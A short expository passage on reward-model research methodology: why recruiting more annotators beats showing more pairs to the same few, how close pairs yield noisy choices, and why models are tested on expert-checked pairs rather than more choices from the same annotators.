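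Showing the same few annotators more pairs would be a poor substitute for recruiting more people, because it would reveal little about how people differ. Close pairs also produce noisy choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated a slight preference in only 17 of 29 cases.

The researchers could then train a separate reward model on the choices from each condition and test each model on new pairs that experts had checked for quality. Testing the models on more choices from the same annotators would not be enough, because a model that had learned the annotators' shared bias would predict those choices well.
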